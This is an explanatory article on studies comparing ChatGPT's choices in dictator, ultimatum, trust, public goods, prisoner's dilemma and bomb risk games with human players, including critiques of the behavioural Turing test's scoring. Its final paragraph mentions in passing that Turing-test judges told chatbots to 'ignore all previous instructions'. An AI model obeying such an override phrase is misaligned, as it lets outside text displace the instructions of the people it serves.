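# Whether chatbots are more prosocial and less varied than human subject pools

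## The games, the players and the two claims

Behavioural economists study generosity, trust and cooperation with short games played for money. A player reads the instructions, makes one or a few choices, and earns an amount that depends on those choices and often on someone else's. The rules fit on a page and the answer is usually a number, so researchers can give the same game to a secondary-school class, volunteers in a university laboratory or a computer program. In recent years they have given these games to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that use a large language model to reply in writing, and compared the replies with people's choices.

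This work has led to two claims. The first is that chatbots choose more generously and cooperatively than people, and the second is that their choices vary less. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) made both claims about ChatGPT in *A Turing Test*, still the best-known comparison of this kind. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) restated the second claim for the language models of late 2026. Either claim could be true without the other. A program that always kept every dollar would vary less than people but also be less generous, while a program whose gifts varied as much as people's could still give more on average.

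A player makes a prosocial choice, whether generous or cooperative, by giving up or risking some of their own payoff to raise another player's. Whether a choice counts as prosocial depends on what a player who cared only about money would have done, which takes a little reasoning to work out in some of the games.

### Six games and their selfish benchmarks

The rules and sums below come from Mei and colleagues, who used six games. Saxena and colleagues used all of them except the prisoner's dilemma.

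In the **dictator game**, one player (the dictator) divides $100 with a second player, who must accept the split. The dictator earns the most by keeping everything, and giving brings nothing in return, so economists treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism. This game tests the claim about generosity more directly than any other in the set.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a split of $100, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both players with nothing. The responder names the lowest offer he or she would take. The payoff-maximising answer is $1, because a dollar is more than nothing. Economists read a higher minimum as a concern for fairness or as spite, because someone who turns down $20 loses $20 to make the proposer lose $80. A low minimum is harder to interpret because it costs the responder nothing and benefits the proposer, so a selfish responder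 and a kind one might both name $1.

A purely selfish proposer's best offer depends on what the responder will accept. It is $1 if the responder will take anything, and higher if the responder might reject a low offer. Suppose a proposer believes that three in ten responders would accept $10 and nearly all would accept $50. Offering $10 then earns the proposer 0.3 × $90 = $27 on average, while offering $50 earns nearly $50, so even a purely selfish proposer would do better to offer half. Economists use the proposer's role to study fairness, but a proposer may make a fair offer only to avoid rejection. Comparing the offer with what the same player gives as dictator helps separate these motives, because the recipient in the dictator game can't reject the split. In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, 121 undergraduates at Hokkaido University played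 the dictator game and then three versions of the ultimatum game.

The **trust game** also has two roles. An investor starts with $100 and sends any part of it to a banker. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the banker returns any part of the tripled sum. A selfish banker returns nothing, so an investor who expects this sends nothing, even though sending all $100 would have given the pair $300 to share. If the investor sends $50, the banker receives $150. Returning $50 leaves the investor with the original $100, returning $75 splits the $150 evenly, and returning $100 repays the $50 plus half the profit. Even a selfish investor therefore has reason to send money if he or she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum, so economists take the investor's choice as a measure of trust. The banker moves last and has nothing to gain by returning money, so a generous return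 suggests some mixture of fairness, altruism and reciprocity (repaying kindness with kindness).

The **public goods game** has four players with $20 each. Every player decides how much to put into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the total contributed, including those who contributed nothing. A player who puts in *c* dollars earns

20 − *c* + ½ × (total contributed by all four).

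Each dollar put in the pot pays fifty cents to each of the four players, including the contributor. The group gains a net dollar but the contributor loses fifty cents, so the selfish choice is to contribute $0 whatever the others do. Each player ends with $40 if all four contribute everything, and keeps $20 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. Economists interpret contributions as altruism or cooperation, and their absence as free-riding.

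In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose a card at the same time, "push" to cooperate or "pull" to defect. If both push, they earn $400 each, and if both pull, they earn $300 each. If only one pulls, that player earns $700 and the other gets nothing. A player earns more by pulling whichever card the other chooses, so a selfish player defects in a single round, even though both players earn more if they both push than if they both pull.

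Mei and colleagues' version lasts five rounds, which makes the benchmark less clear. In the textbook argument, both players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. The fourth round then has no future cooperation to protect, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. But this argument holds only if both players are selfish and each knows that the other is. One player might instead expect the other to play "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Against such a partner, defecting in all five rounds earns $1,900, while cooperating four times and defecting in the fifth round earns $2,300. Cooperation in the first round may therefore reflect kindness or calculation. Economists use the game to study cooperation, reciprocity and strategic reasoning, but they can't always separate them.

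The **bomb risk game** has only one player, who chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earns a point for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Opening *k* boxes earns an average of *k* × (100 − *k*)/100 points. This average is highest at 50 boxes, where it is 25 points, and drops to 9 points at either 10 or 90 boxes. A player who opens fewer than 50 accepts a lower average for a better chance of keeping something, which economists call risk aversion. Because the choice doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, the game is relevant only to whether chatbots vary less than people, not to whether they are prosocial.

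### The subject pool

Researchers compare the chatbot's choices with those of a group of people, called the subject pool. On a university campus, the term also has the narrower meaning of a standing list of volunteers. *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender* describes one such list. Before each session, the organisers email an invitation to a random selection of the students on it. Those who want to take part register on a website, and they receive $7 for showing up plus whatever they earn through their choices.

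Economists rely on students mostly for convenience. *Is there a link between endowment inequality and deception?*, which also recruited chess players, gives the usual reasons: students are easy to find, their time is cheap, and they learn quickly, partly because their studies train them to solve abstract problems. But *Experimental subjects are not different* (Exadaktylos, Espín and Branas-Garza, 2013) reports a concern across the natural and social sciences that student volunteers may systematically bias results.

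How generous a chatbot looks depends on the people it is compared with. In *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, Belot, Duch and Miller found that students were more likely than non-students to play selfishly, so a chatbot could look generous compared with students but ordinary compared with other people. Mei and colleagues took their human players from a teaching platform used mostly in colleges and high schools.

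Laboratory players normally play for real money, although experimenters rarely pay out every game. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), participants played five economic games knowing that a bonus would depend on their choices. The researchers had randomly picked the dictator game beforehand to determine the bonus, and they paired the participants afterwards to calculate the payments.

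### How a chatbot plays

A chatbot gets the game as a written message. For the dictator game, Mei and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was paired with another player, that its role was to divide $100, and that the other player would simply receive its choice. They asked for one concrete choice, with the amount for the other player in square brackets. Software extracted the number from each reply, and the researchers checked it by hand and threw out replies without a valid choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reported the partner's card after each round before asking for the next choice.

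To collect more than one answer, they ran most roles in 30 separate sessions, each with no record of the earlier ones. Saxena and colleagues used the same prompting method, including the background instruction that the model is "a helpful assistant", and repeated each game 50 times with each model.

The chatbot's stakes are hypothetical. The instructions describe payoffs that nobody will pay, so a chatbot that gives away $50 loses no money, and "gives up some of its own payoff" describes only its answer. Economists are wary of hypothetical answers from people too. Saxena and colleagues cite research in which what people say in surveys does not always match what they do.

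Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, much of it from the internet. They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which uses instructions, example answers, and ratings of its replies by people or automated raters. A chatbot that gives away half its money might have learned to do so at either stage.

When the instructions stay the same, a chatbot's choices vary between sessions essentially because the software draws its words at random. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely word, so repeated sessions give nearly the same reply. At 1, the setting Mei and colleagues used, the software draws from the model's probabilities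 unchanged.

### Describing a set of choices

Three statistics describe most of what the comparisons measure. If five people, as dictators, give away $0, $20, $30, $50 and $50, the mean is the total divided by the number of people, $150 / 5 = $30. The mode is the most common gift, $50. The variance measures spread by averaging the squared distances of the gifts from the mean. The distances here are 30, 10, 0, 20 and 20, so the variance is 1,800 / 5 = 360. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about $19, and is in dollars, like the gifts.

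A chatbot that gave $50 in all five sessions would be more generous than these people on average, with a mean of $50. Its variance would be 0, but its mode would match theirs, because $50 was also the most common human choice. A chatbot that gave $30 each time would match their mean but still show no variation, and only one of the five people chose that amount. Whether a chatbot resembles people therefore depends a good deal on which of these statistics a researcher compares.

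Mei and colleagues call their method, which compares single choices, a Turing test. The name comes from the imitation game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. In that game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a form in which one player is a person, the other is a machine, and both try to pass as the human. A test of choices instead uses a number, such as a $50 gift, and a record of how often people chose the same, with no conversation or interrogator.

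## ChatGPT against 88,595 classroom players

Mei, Xie and colleagues published *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2024. It is the journal version of the study whose six games appear above, and much of ChatGPT's reputation for choosing more generously than people comes from it. The evidence for this is strong in some of the games, weak in others, and absent in a few.

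### Two models and nine years of classroom games

Mei and colleagues mainly tested fixed versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 from 14 March 2023. They kept the default temperature of 1 and the "helpful assistant" instruction. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, they ran 30 sessions per role and dropped invalid replies without replacing them. GPT-4 gave invalid replies 1.33% of the time and GPT-3.5 12.67% of the time, so some GPT-3.5 averages are based on fewer than 30 choices. In the other games, they kept asking until they had 30 valid answers for public goods, 80 for bomb risk and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested the free and paid versions of the ChatGPT website in February 2023.

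The human choices come from MobLab Classroom, a teaching platform. The data cover 88,595 people in 59 countries, who played in 15,236 sessions between 2015 and 2023. About 57% of the sessions took place in the United States. The players read the same instructions as the chatbots.

Walter Yuan, one of the study's four authors, is MobLab's chief executive. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the same platform, discloses that two others, Matthew Jackson and Qiaozhu Mei, advise the company and own stakes in it. It also notes that many of the classroom games paid the students nothing. This makes the comparison with a chatbot fairer in one way, since many of the people were dividing imaginary dollars too, but unpaid students may play differently from paid volunteers. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining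 and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examined about 20,000 observations of trading and ultimatum bargaining from 2,000 classroom experiments. According to Jackson and colleagues, the main patterns were broadly consistent with laboratory results and held up under the different incentives that instructors used.

### Choices game by game

Jackson and colleagues give human means and standard deviations for every role except the prisoner's dilemma. Their sample overlaps heavily with the earlier one but isn't identical. The chatbot figures, and the human figure for the prisoner's dilemma, come from Mei and colleagues.

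| Choice | People: mean (SD) | GPT-3.5: mean (SD) | GPT-4: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift, of $100 | 25.7 (21.7) | 35.2 (13.5) | 50 (0) |
| Ultimatum offer, of $100 | 44.1 (20.0) | 45.2 (12.1) | 50 (0) |
| Lowest offer accepted, of $100 | 34.9 (20.3) | 32.5 (14.7) | peaks at 1 and 50 |
| Investment in the trust game, of $100 | 42.0 (36.1) | 36.3 (12.7) | ≈46 (≈7) |
| Banker's return, of $150 | 59.4 (39.5) | 112.5 (27.5) | ≈89 (≈12) |
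| Public goods contribution, of $20 | 8.9 (5.8) | ≈11.2 (≈1.5) | ≈10.3 (≈0.5) |
| Boxes opened, of 100 | 45.4 (24.7) | 39.8 (16.3) | 57.6 (17.4) |
| First-round cooperation | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

Entries marked ≈ follow from the average payoffs and standard errors in the study. For example, each dollar invested in the trust game adds $2 to the pair's combined payoff, so GPT-4's average combined payoff of $192.14 implies an average investment of about $46.

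In the **dictator game**, the most direct test of generosity, GPT-4 gave away $50 of its $100 in every session, while people gave away $25.86 on average. GPT-3.5 gave between $20 and $80, most often $30. Many people kept the whole $100, but neither model ever did.

GPT-3.5's gifts also depended on the wording. When the researchers asked it to explain its choice, its average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20 and its most common gift became $50. When the prompt mentioned a game host who handed over the money, the average was $41.70. GPT-4 still gave $50 under both wordings.

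GPT-4 was also generous as the **banker** in the trust game. When the investor sent $50, the banker received $150. GPT-4 most often returned $100 of this, and otherwise tended to return $75. Returning $50 would have left both players with $100, because the investor had kept $50. People returned about $59 on average, fairly close to that even split. GPT-4's average return left the investor with $139 and the banker with $61. GPT-3.5 returned even more, and sometimes the entire $150. The banker instructions that Jackson and colleagues print include the words "the goal for each player is to earn more", so if the 2023 prompt had the same wording, both models gave this money away despite that goal.

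When the investor sent all $100, GPT-4 was less generous relative to the sum at stake. It most often returned half of the $300, which in this case left the two players with equal amounts. If it had repaid the investment plus half the profit, as before, it would have returned $200.

In the first round of the **prisoner's dilemma**, GPT-4 cooperated, or "pushed", about twice as often as people, 45.1% of whom did so. Against those people, a player who pushed could expect about $180 and a player who pulled about $480. Pushing therefore cost the player $300 in that round and raised the partner's expected payoff by $400. In a separate set of full five-round games, GPT-4 opened by pushing in 29 of 30 sessions and GPT-3.5 in 21 of 30.

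This cooperation was conditional, at least briefly. If the partner pulled in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had pushed switched to pulling in the second, as tit for tat requires. The partner pulled again in the second round, but 25 of 30 GPT-4 sessions went back to pushing in the third, as did 14 of 30 GPT-3.5 sessions. The partner then pushed twice, and the same numbers of sessions pushed in the fifth and last round. Those last-round pushes are better evidence of kindness than the first-round ones, provided the model took into account that the game was about to end.

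The evidence that chatbots are more prosocial than people is much weaker for the investor role in the trust game. GPT-4 sent about $46, only slightly more than the human average of $42. GPT-3.5 sent $36.30, less than the average of about $44 for the people in Mei and colleagues' sample, although their paper says both models invested more than people on average. GPT-3.5 still sent more than the median person, who sent $30 in the 2026 data. The paid website version sent only $19.60 on average and most often $10, and its replies stood out for words such as "risk", "losing" and "guarantee".

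Average contributions in the **public goods game** were also close to human ones. GPT-4 put in about $1.40 more than people, a quarter of the human standard deviation, and GPT-3.5 put in about $2.30 more. But GPT-4's contributions varied far less, with a standard deviation roughly a tenth of the human one. It usually contributed half the money, while people contributed anywhere from nothing to everything. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues print may encourage giving, since they describe the common pot as a water cleaning project and have the player contribute $12 in both worked examples.

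As **proposer** in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 again offered $50 every time. The study's payoffs imply that about 92% of human responders would accept that offer, so GPT-4 earned an average of $45.98. Human proposers earned $33.51, because responders would have rejected many of their offers. GPT-4 gave the same amount as dictator, which suggests that it wasn't offering half just to avoid rejection. GPT-3.5 offered $10 more as proposer than as dictator, and people offered about $18 more, so the risk of rejection may explain part of their offers.

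GPT-4 didn't act like a player devoted to fairness when it was the responder. It most often said it would accept as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would do. Its answers had a second peak at $50. The paid website version named $1 in a large majority of sessions. The words that stood out in the replies, including "nothing", "better" and "something", suggest payoff-maximising reasoning, but a low minimum alone doesn't show whether the model is prosocial.

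GPT-4's demands as the responder were easy to shift. It demanded $1 in most sessions when the background instruction made it a mathematician, and usually $50 when the instruction made it a legislator. It also demanded more on average when the prompt gave the proposer's gender, whichever gender it was. If it had already played the proposer in the same session, its median demand fell to $15.

In the **bomb risk game**, both models most often opened 50 boxes, the number that maximises the average payoff, while a distinct group of people opened only one. In 13.8% of its first-round choices, GPT-4 opened 99 boxes, which earns less than one point on average. GPT-3.5 became more cautious after explosions. It opened an average of 39.8 boxes in the first round, 26.4 after one explosion and 14.8 after two, even though the bomb's position in each round didn't depend on the previous round.

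### Estimating the weight on one's own payoff

Mei and colleagues also summarised the choices with a single number. They asked what a player would have to care about for choices like these to make sense, which economists call a revealed-preference analysis. They began with a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the player would value it:

utility = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

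The own-payoff weight *b* is 1 for a purely selfish player and 0 for a purely selfless one. A player with *b* = 0.5 cares equally about both players' payoffs, so wants the total to be as large as possible.

To estimate *b*, they first worked out what each possible action would earn, on average, for the player and for a partner drawn at random from the human data. They then took a value of *b*, scored every action with the formula, and found the highest score available. An action with that score is the best response to human partners for a player with that *b*. Next they measured how far each actual choice fell short of the best score, as a proportion, and squared the shortfall:

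error = (1 − utility of the actual choice / utility of the best response)².

They averaged these errors over the choices in each game and then over the games. They repeated the calculation for other values of *b* to get a curve, whose lowest point is the best-fitting weight.

For example, GPT-4 gave $50 as dictator. At *b* = 1, keeping everything scores 100 and giving $50 scores 50, so the shortfall is half and the error is 0.25. At *b* = 0.6, the scores are 60 and 50, so the shortfall is a sixth and the error is about 0.03. At *b* = 0.5, both actions score 50 and the error is zero.

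Averaged over all the games with a partner, the errors were as follows:

| Weight *b* | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purely selfless) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 (purely selfish) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The best-fitting weight was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. Mei and colleagues conclude that the chatbots act as if they maximise the average of the two players' payoffs.

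That conclusion is tentative, because the curves are almost flat between these two weights. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the error for humans by only about 0.01 and doesn't change either model's error to two decimal places. The players differ more clearly at the ends of the curves. A purely selfish formula fits people's choices much better than a purely selfless one, while the selfless formula fits GPT-4's choices slightly better.

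Another problem is that *b* = 0.5 fits any choice in three of the games' roles. A dictator's gift moves money from one player to the other without changing the total, and so does a banker's return. A dollar contributed in the public goods game costs the player what it gives any one partner, so their combined payoff also stays the same. The errors at *b* = 0.5 are therefore zero in these roles for both people and chatbots. A dictator with this weight would be as happy to keep everything as to give half, so the formula doesn't explain why GPT-4 always chose $50.

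The prisoner's dilemma is more informative. Pushing costs the player $300 and gives the partner $400, so it is the better choice when 300*b* is less than 400(1 − *b*), which means *b*, the weight on the player's own payoff, is below about 0.57. GPT-4's frequent pushing implies a weight below that level if only a single round matters to the player.

### Why the ultimatum game looks selfish

In the ultimatum game, the best-fitting weight for the models was 1, even though they always offered half. For the proposer, this is because $50 is close to the most profitable offer, so it fits a selfish player about as well as a fair one. GPT-4's error as proposer rounds to zero for every weight from 0.6 to 1.

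A responder who turns down an offer of $20 loses $20 but costs the proposer $80. With *b* = 1, the formula counts only the responder's $20, while any lower weight also counts some of the proposer's larger loss. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore looks like a smaller mistake for a selfish player than for a caring one, and the estimate comes out at 1 even for a responder who gives up money out of anger at the proposer. The formula can't represent spite or a dislike of unequal splits, so a weight of 1 here isn't good evidence that the player is selfish.

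### A version that favours equal splits

Mei and colleagues recognised that the first formula ignores how a total is divided, and they repeated the analysis with square roots:

utility = (*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)².

The square root makes each extra dollar count for less the more a player already has. At *b* = 0.5, an even split of $100 scores 50, while keeping everything scores 25. A dictator with this weight would now choose the even split over every other division, as GPT-4 did.

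The square-root formula separates people from the models more clearly. In the dictator game, the weight that best fits people rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while 0.5 still fits GPT-4 almost perfectly. A second method, in which players choose higher-scoring actions more often but not always, gave dictator weights of 0.658 for people, 0.582 for GPT-3.5 and 0.500 for GPT-4 with the same formula. For the banker the weights were 0.475, 0.300 and 0.395, so GPT-3.5 was the least selfish player in that role. The original formula had put the three dictators between 0.500 and 0.517, too close together to show how differently they behaved.

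A weight estimated in this way describes a model's choices but doesn't identify a goal inside the model. Mei and colleagues point out that neither text prediction nor post-training gives a model a defined objective for dividing money. They knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained either model to play these games in a particular way.

### Generous choices and low agreeableness

The researchers also gave both models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The researchers left the background instruction blank and collected 30 valid answers to each statement. They compared these with 19,719 responses from a public online database. The people who gave those responses are separate from the 88,595 classroom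 players, and the two groups together make up the 108,000 people mentioned in news accounts of the study.

People who score high on agreeableness, the trait that sounds closest to generosity, tend to be accommodating and cooperative. Both models scored below the median, with GPT-4 more agreeable than 32.4% of respondents and GPT-3.5 more agreeable than 17.2%. Their other scores were mostly nearer the middle, except that GPT-3.5 scored higher on openness than only 5% of respondents.

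In Stanford University's *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, Jackson explained that agreeableness differs from cooperation. A government official might refuse a request very politely, which is agreeable but not cooperative. Jackson thought the chatbot does roughly the reverse, acting for the common benefit but less agreeably. Mei and colleagues also treat agreeableness as a personality trait and cooperation as a behavioural tendency.

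The questionnaire may also reveal little about a chatbot. A chatbot doesn't go to parties, so it isn't clear what would make its answer to an item about being the life of the party true. On the agreeableness items, 8.77% of GPT-4's replies and 17.35% of GPT-3.5's were invalid, and the researchers replaced them by asking again. If invalid replies were more common in sessions that would have produced high or low ratings, the scores could be too low or too high. The mismatch still shows that a model's description of itself is a poor guide to how it will divide $100.

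### How the researchers interpreted the results

Mei and colleagues wrote that the chatbots' departures from typical human behaviour were in a positive direction, which might suit the technology to negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. In the University of Michigan's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei called the results "more optimistic than concerning" and said they should increase people's trust in AI for certain tasks.

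These games are weak evidence of how a chatbot would perform in such jobs. Giving away half of an imaginary $100 doesn't show how it would treat a client whose interests conflict with someone else's. A negotiator who concedes half at once might be pleasant to bargain with but a poor choice to represent you. GPT-4's willingness to accept $1 as a responder would also be a handicap when negotiating for a client.

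The narrow spread worried the researchers more. They cautioned that it isn't directly comparable with the human spread, which comes from many different people, because the chatbot's answers all come from one model. But one chatbot serves a very large number of users, and they saw a risk that personalities and strategies would become less diverse if it took over decisions that many different people now make. Mei told the University of Michigan that the narrow spread limits the chatbot's use in product design, policymaking and education, where differences in what people want matter. Mei hoped that future systems would represent the whole human range instead of an "average human".

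The paper lists further limits. The human players were students, and six games cover only a small part of social behaviour. The two chatbots were among a growing number and were tested at one point in their development. The paper presents the results as an illustration of a method, not as a general description of AI. Jackson told Stanford University that it wasn't clear how stable the behaviours would be or how the bots would act in other situations. The study's data give reason for that doubt, since asking GPT-3.5 to explain its choice changed its average gift by $11.

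## How the behavioural Turing test scores a choice

Mei and colleagues recorded what ChatGPT chose and used a behavioural Turing test to score how human its choices looked. Based on these scores, Stanford University announced that GPT-4 "was not distinguishable from its human counterparts", while Santa Fe Institute's *A test of AI personalities and behavior* called the older model's behaviour "detectably non-human". A model can score very well on this test while choosing quite differently from people as a group.

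For each role, the researchers drew one choice at random from the model's sessions and one from the human data, then looked up which was more common among people. The model won the draw if its choice was more common, lost if it was rarer, and tied if both were equally common, usually because they were the same choice. They made 10,000 such draws. As a benchmark, they also put a second randomly drawn person in the model's place.

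Saxena and colleagues replaced the random draws with an exact formula. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who chose option *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of the model's answers on that option, the win rate is

*W* = Σₖ Σₗ *q*ₖ *p*ₗ **1**{*p*ₖ > *p*ₗ}.

The product *q*ₖ *p*ₗ is the probability that the model's choice is *k* and the person's is *l*. The last term equals 1 if *k* is more common among people than *l*, and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the pairs in which the model wins. Reversing the inequality gives the share of losses, and the remaining share is ties.

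### A perfect copy loses to a constant

Suppose that 30% of people give $0 as dictator, 20% give $25 and 50% give $50. A model that always gives $50 wins the 50% of comparisons in which the person gave $0 or $25, and ties the other 50%.

A model that copied people perfectly would give $0, $25 and $50 in the same proportions as they do. It would win if it gave $50 and the person gave something else (0.5 × 0.5 = 25%), or if it gave $0 and the person gave $25 (0.3 × 0.2 = 6%), for a total of 31%. It would lose equally often and tie in the remaining 38% of draws.

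The copy does worse because each option has a fixed win rate: 50% for $50, 20% for $0 and 0% for $25. A model that mixes the options gets a weighted average of these rates, so every answer other than $50 lowers its score. No model can beat one that always makes the most common human choice. Saxena and colleagues say this is why some models seem to "beat" humans at being human-like.

The highest possible win rate depends on how much people's choices vary. If 90% of people gave $50, a model that always gave $50 would win only 10% of draws and tie the rest. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the human benchmark for the same game.

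The score also doesn't depend on how close a choice is to what people do. In the example, a model that always gave $49 would lose every draw, because nobody gave exactly $49. Saxena and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the answers into ten equal bins before scoring, so that $50 and $52 count as the same choice, but $49 and $50 still fall into different bins.

### Measuring the whole distribution

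The Wasserstein distance avoids both problems. It is the smallest average amount by which the choices in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. To turn the constant $50 into the human distribution above, 30% of the choices must move $50 (down to $0) and 20% must move $25, so the distance is 0.3 × $50 + 0.2 × $25 = $20. The perfect copy already matches the human distribution, so its distance is $0.

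Saxena and colleagues write the same quantity as the area between two cumulative curves:

distance = ∫ |*U*(*x*) − *V*(*x*)| d*x*,

where *U*(*x*) and *V*(*x*) are the shares of choices at or below *x* in the two distributions. In the example, 30% of people are at or below any amount from $0 up to $25, and 50% from there up to $50, while the constant model has no choices below $50. The area is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 25 = 20, as before. To compare games with different ranges, they divide by the width of the range, so $20 out of $100 becomes 20%.

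Here are both measures for several imaginary models playing against the same people:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $50 | 50% | 50% | 0% | $20 |
| Perfect copy of people | 31% | 38% | 31% | $0 |
| $0, $25 or $50 at random | 23% | 33% | 43% | $5 |
| Always $49 | 0% | 0% | 100% | $20 |
| Always $0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | $30 |

The Wasserstein distance also has a weakness, which is that a player choosing at random can score well on it. The random player uses no information about people beyond the three options, yet it gets within $5 of the human distribution, much closer than any of the constant players. Saxena and colleagues found random choice hard to beat on this measure in the real games, partly because human choices are sometimes spread almost evenly. A short distance is therefore good evidence of a human-like spread, but not of insight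 into which choices people favour.

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), written by the 2024 study's four authors and four others, adds the Wasserstein distance to the earlier method. It explains that the Turing test is useful for judging whether an AI can act like a single human player, but can't capture the full range of human behaviour.

The same problem affects other scores that reward likely choices. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, trained a small neural network on human data for each of 25 psychological tasks, then scored AI agents by the average log probability the network gave their actions. In the dictator example, a model that always gave $50 would score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 on such a measure, better than the perfect copy's average of about −1.03. Cao and colleagues, who also report other measures, found that giving agents a memory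 raised their scores mainly by making their choices more predictable, not more human-like.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Averaged over the eight roles, GPT-4 won 45.2% of its draws and lost 31.3%, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%. When two people faced each other, each won 39.5% of the time, so GPT-4 did better than the human benchmark and GPT-3.5 did worse. Results varied widely between roles.

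| Role | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 ties | GPT-4 loses | GPT-3.5 wins | Person wins against person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 14.3% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 34.9% | 39.6% |
| Ultimatum responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Trust investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 22.4% | 42.4% |
| Trust banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 52.5% | 41.3% |
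| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 19.7% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 61.7% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 10.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-3.5's public goods score looks like a mistake. The study reports 19.7% wins and 60.6% ties, but a model can tie that often only if about 60% of people made equally common choices. People would then have tied with each other in at least 37% of draws, but they tied in only 14.1%. If the win and tie figures were accidentally swapped, correcting them would make GPT-3.5's average win rate about 35%, still below the human benchmark.

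As an investor in the trust game, GPT-4 lost almost two thirds of its draws even though its average investment was close to the human one. It usually sent about half its money, whereas people tended towards one extreme or the other. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5's average gift was nearer to the human average than GPT-4's, and its gifts varied more, but it won only 14.3% of its draws because it often gave amounts that few people chose.

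GPT-4 did worst in the prisoner's dilemma, where the arithmetic is simple because there are only two options. In the first round, 54.9% of people defected, so defecting counts as the more human choice. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of its first-round choices, and it lost when it had cooperated and the person had defected, which happened in 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3% of draws. It could win only when it had defected and the person had cooperated, which happened in 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8% of draws.

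That result depends on a narrow majority. If 51% of people had cooperated instead of 45%, the same choices by GPT-4 would have won about 45% of draws and lost about 4%, adding roughly five points to its overall average. A measure that can change this much is sensitive to who happens to be in the sample. When Saxena and colleagues resampled data from a survey of household spending, win rates moved far more than a distributional measure did.

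### Working backwards from a constant player

GPT-4 gave $50 in every session as dictator, so its scores can also be used to infer how people chose. It tied only when the person made an equally common choice, which in practice means another gift of $50, so about 20.6% of people gave that amount. It lost 33.9% of the time, so about a third of people made a more common choice. They must all have made the same one, because two choices that were each more common than $50 would together account for more than 41% of people. That choice was almost certainly $0, because many people kept the whole $100.

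As ultimatum proposer, GPT-4 made the same choice, a $50 offer, but never lost. This means that $50 must have been the most common human offer. GPT-4 tied with the roughly 33.9% of people who also offered $50 and beat the rest, so its win rate of 66.1% was the highest that any model could have achieved in this role.

The same $50 therefore scored 20 points higher in one role than in the other, and the whole difference comes from what people did.

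### A judge who knows the model

In a footnote, Mei and colleagues describe a judge who knows how often the model makes each choice as well as how often people do. This judge asks how likely each choice is to have come from the model. With even odds beforehand, the probability that a choice *k* came from the model is

*q*ₖ / (*q*ₖ + *p*ₖ).

In the toy example, the constant model always gives $50 and half of people do, so a $50 gift has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of coming from the model. A gift of $0 or $25 must come from a person. A judge who sees one choice from each player identifies the model with certainty when the person gave $0 or $25, and has to guess when both gave $50. The judge is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the perfect copy, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

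According to the footnote, a model that always made the most common human choice would always lose to this judge, though it would in fact tie whenever the person made the same choice. GPT-4's real scores allow the same calculation. When GPT-4 played proposer, where its win rate was the highest possible, an informed judge would pick it out in 66.1% of draws and guess in the rest, and so would be right about 83% of the time. When it played dictator, the judge would be right about 90% of the time.

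Mei and colleagues preferred to compare choices with the human data alone, because they thought that giving the interrogator knowledge of the AI was less in the spirit of Turing's proposal. That is debatable, because the judges in the live conversations run by Jones and Bergen could use whatever they knew about chatbots. Judges who tried tricks known to work on language models, such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, were among the most accurate, although few tried them and it isn't clear that the tricks were the reason for their accuracy.

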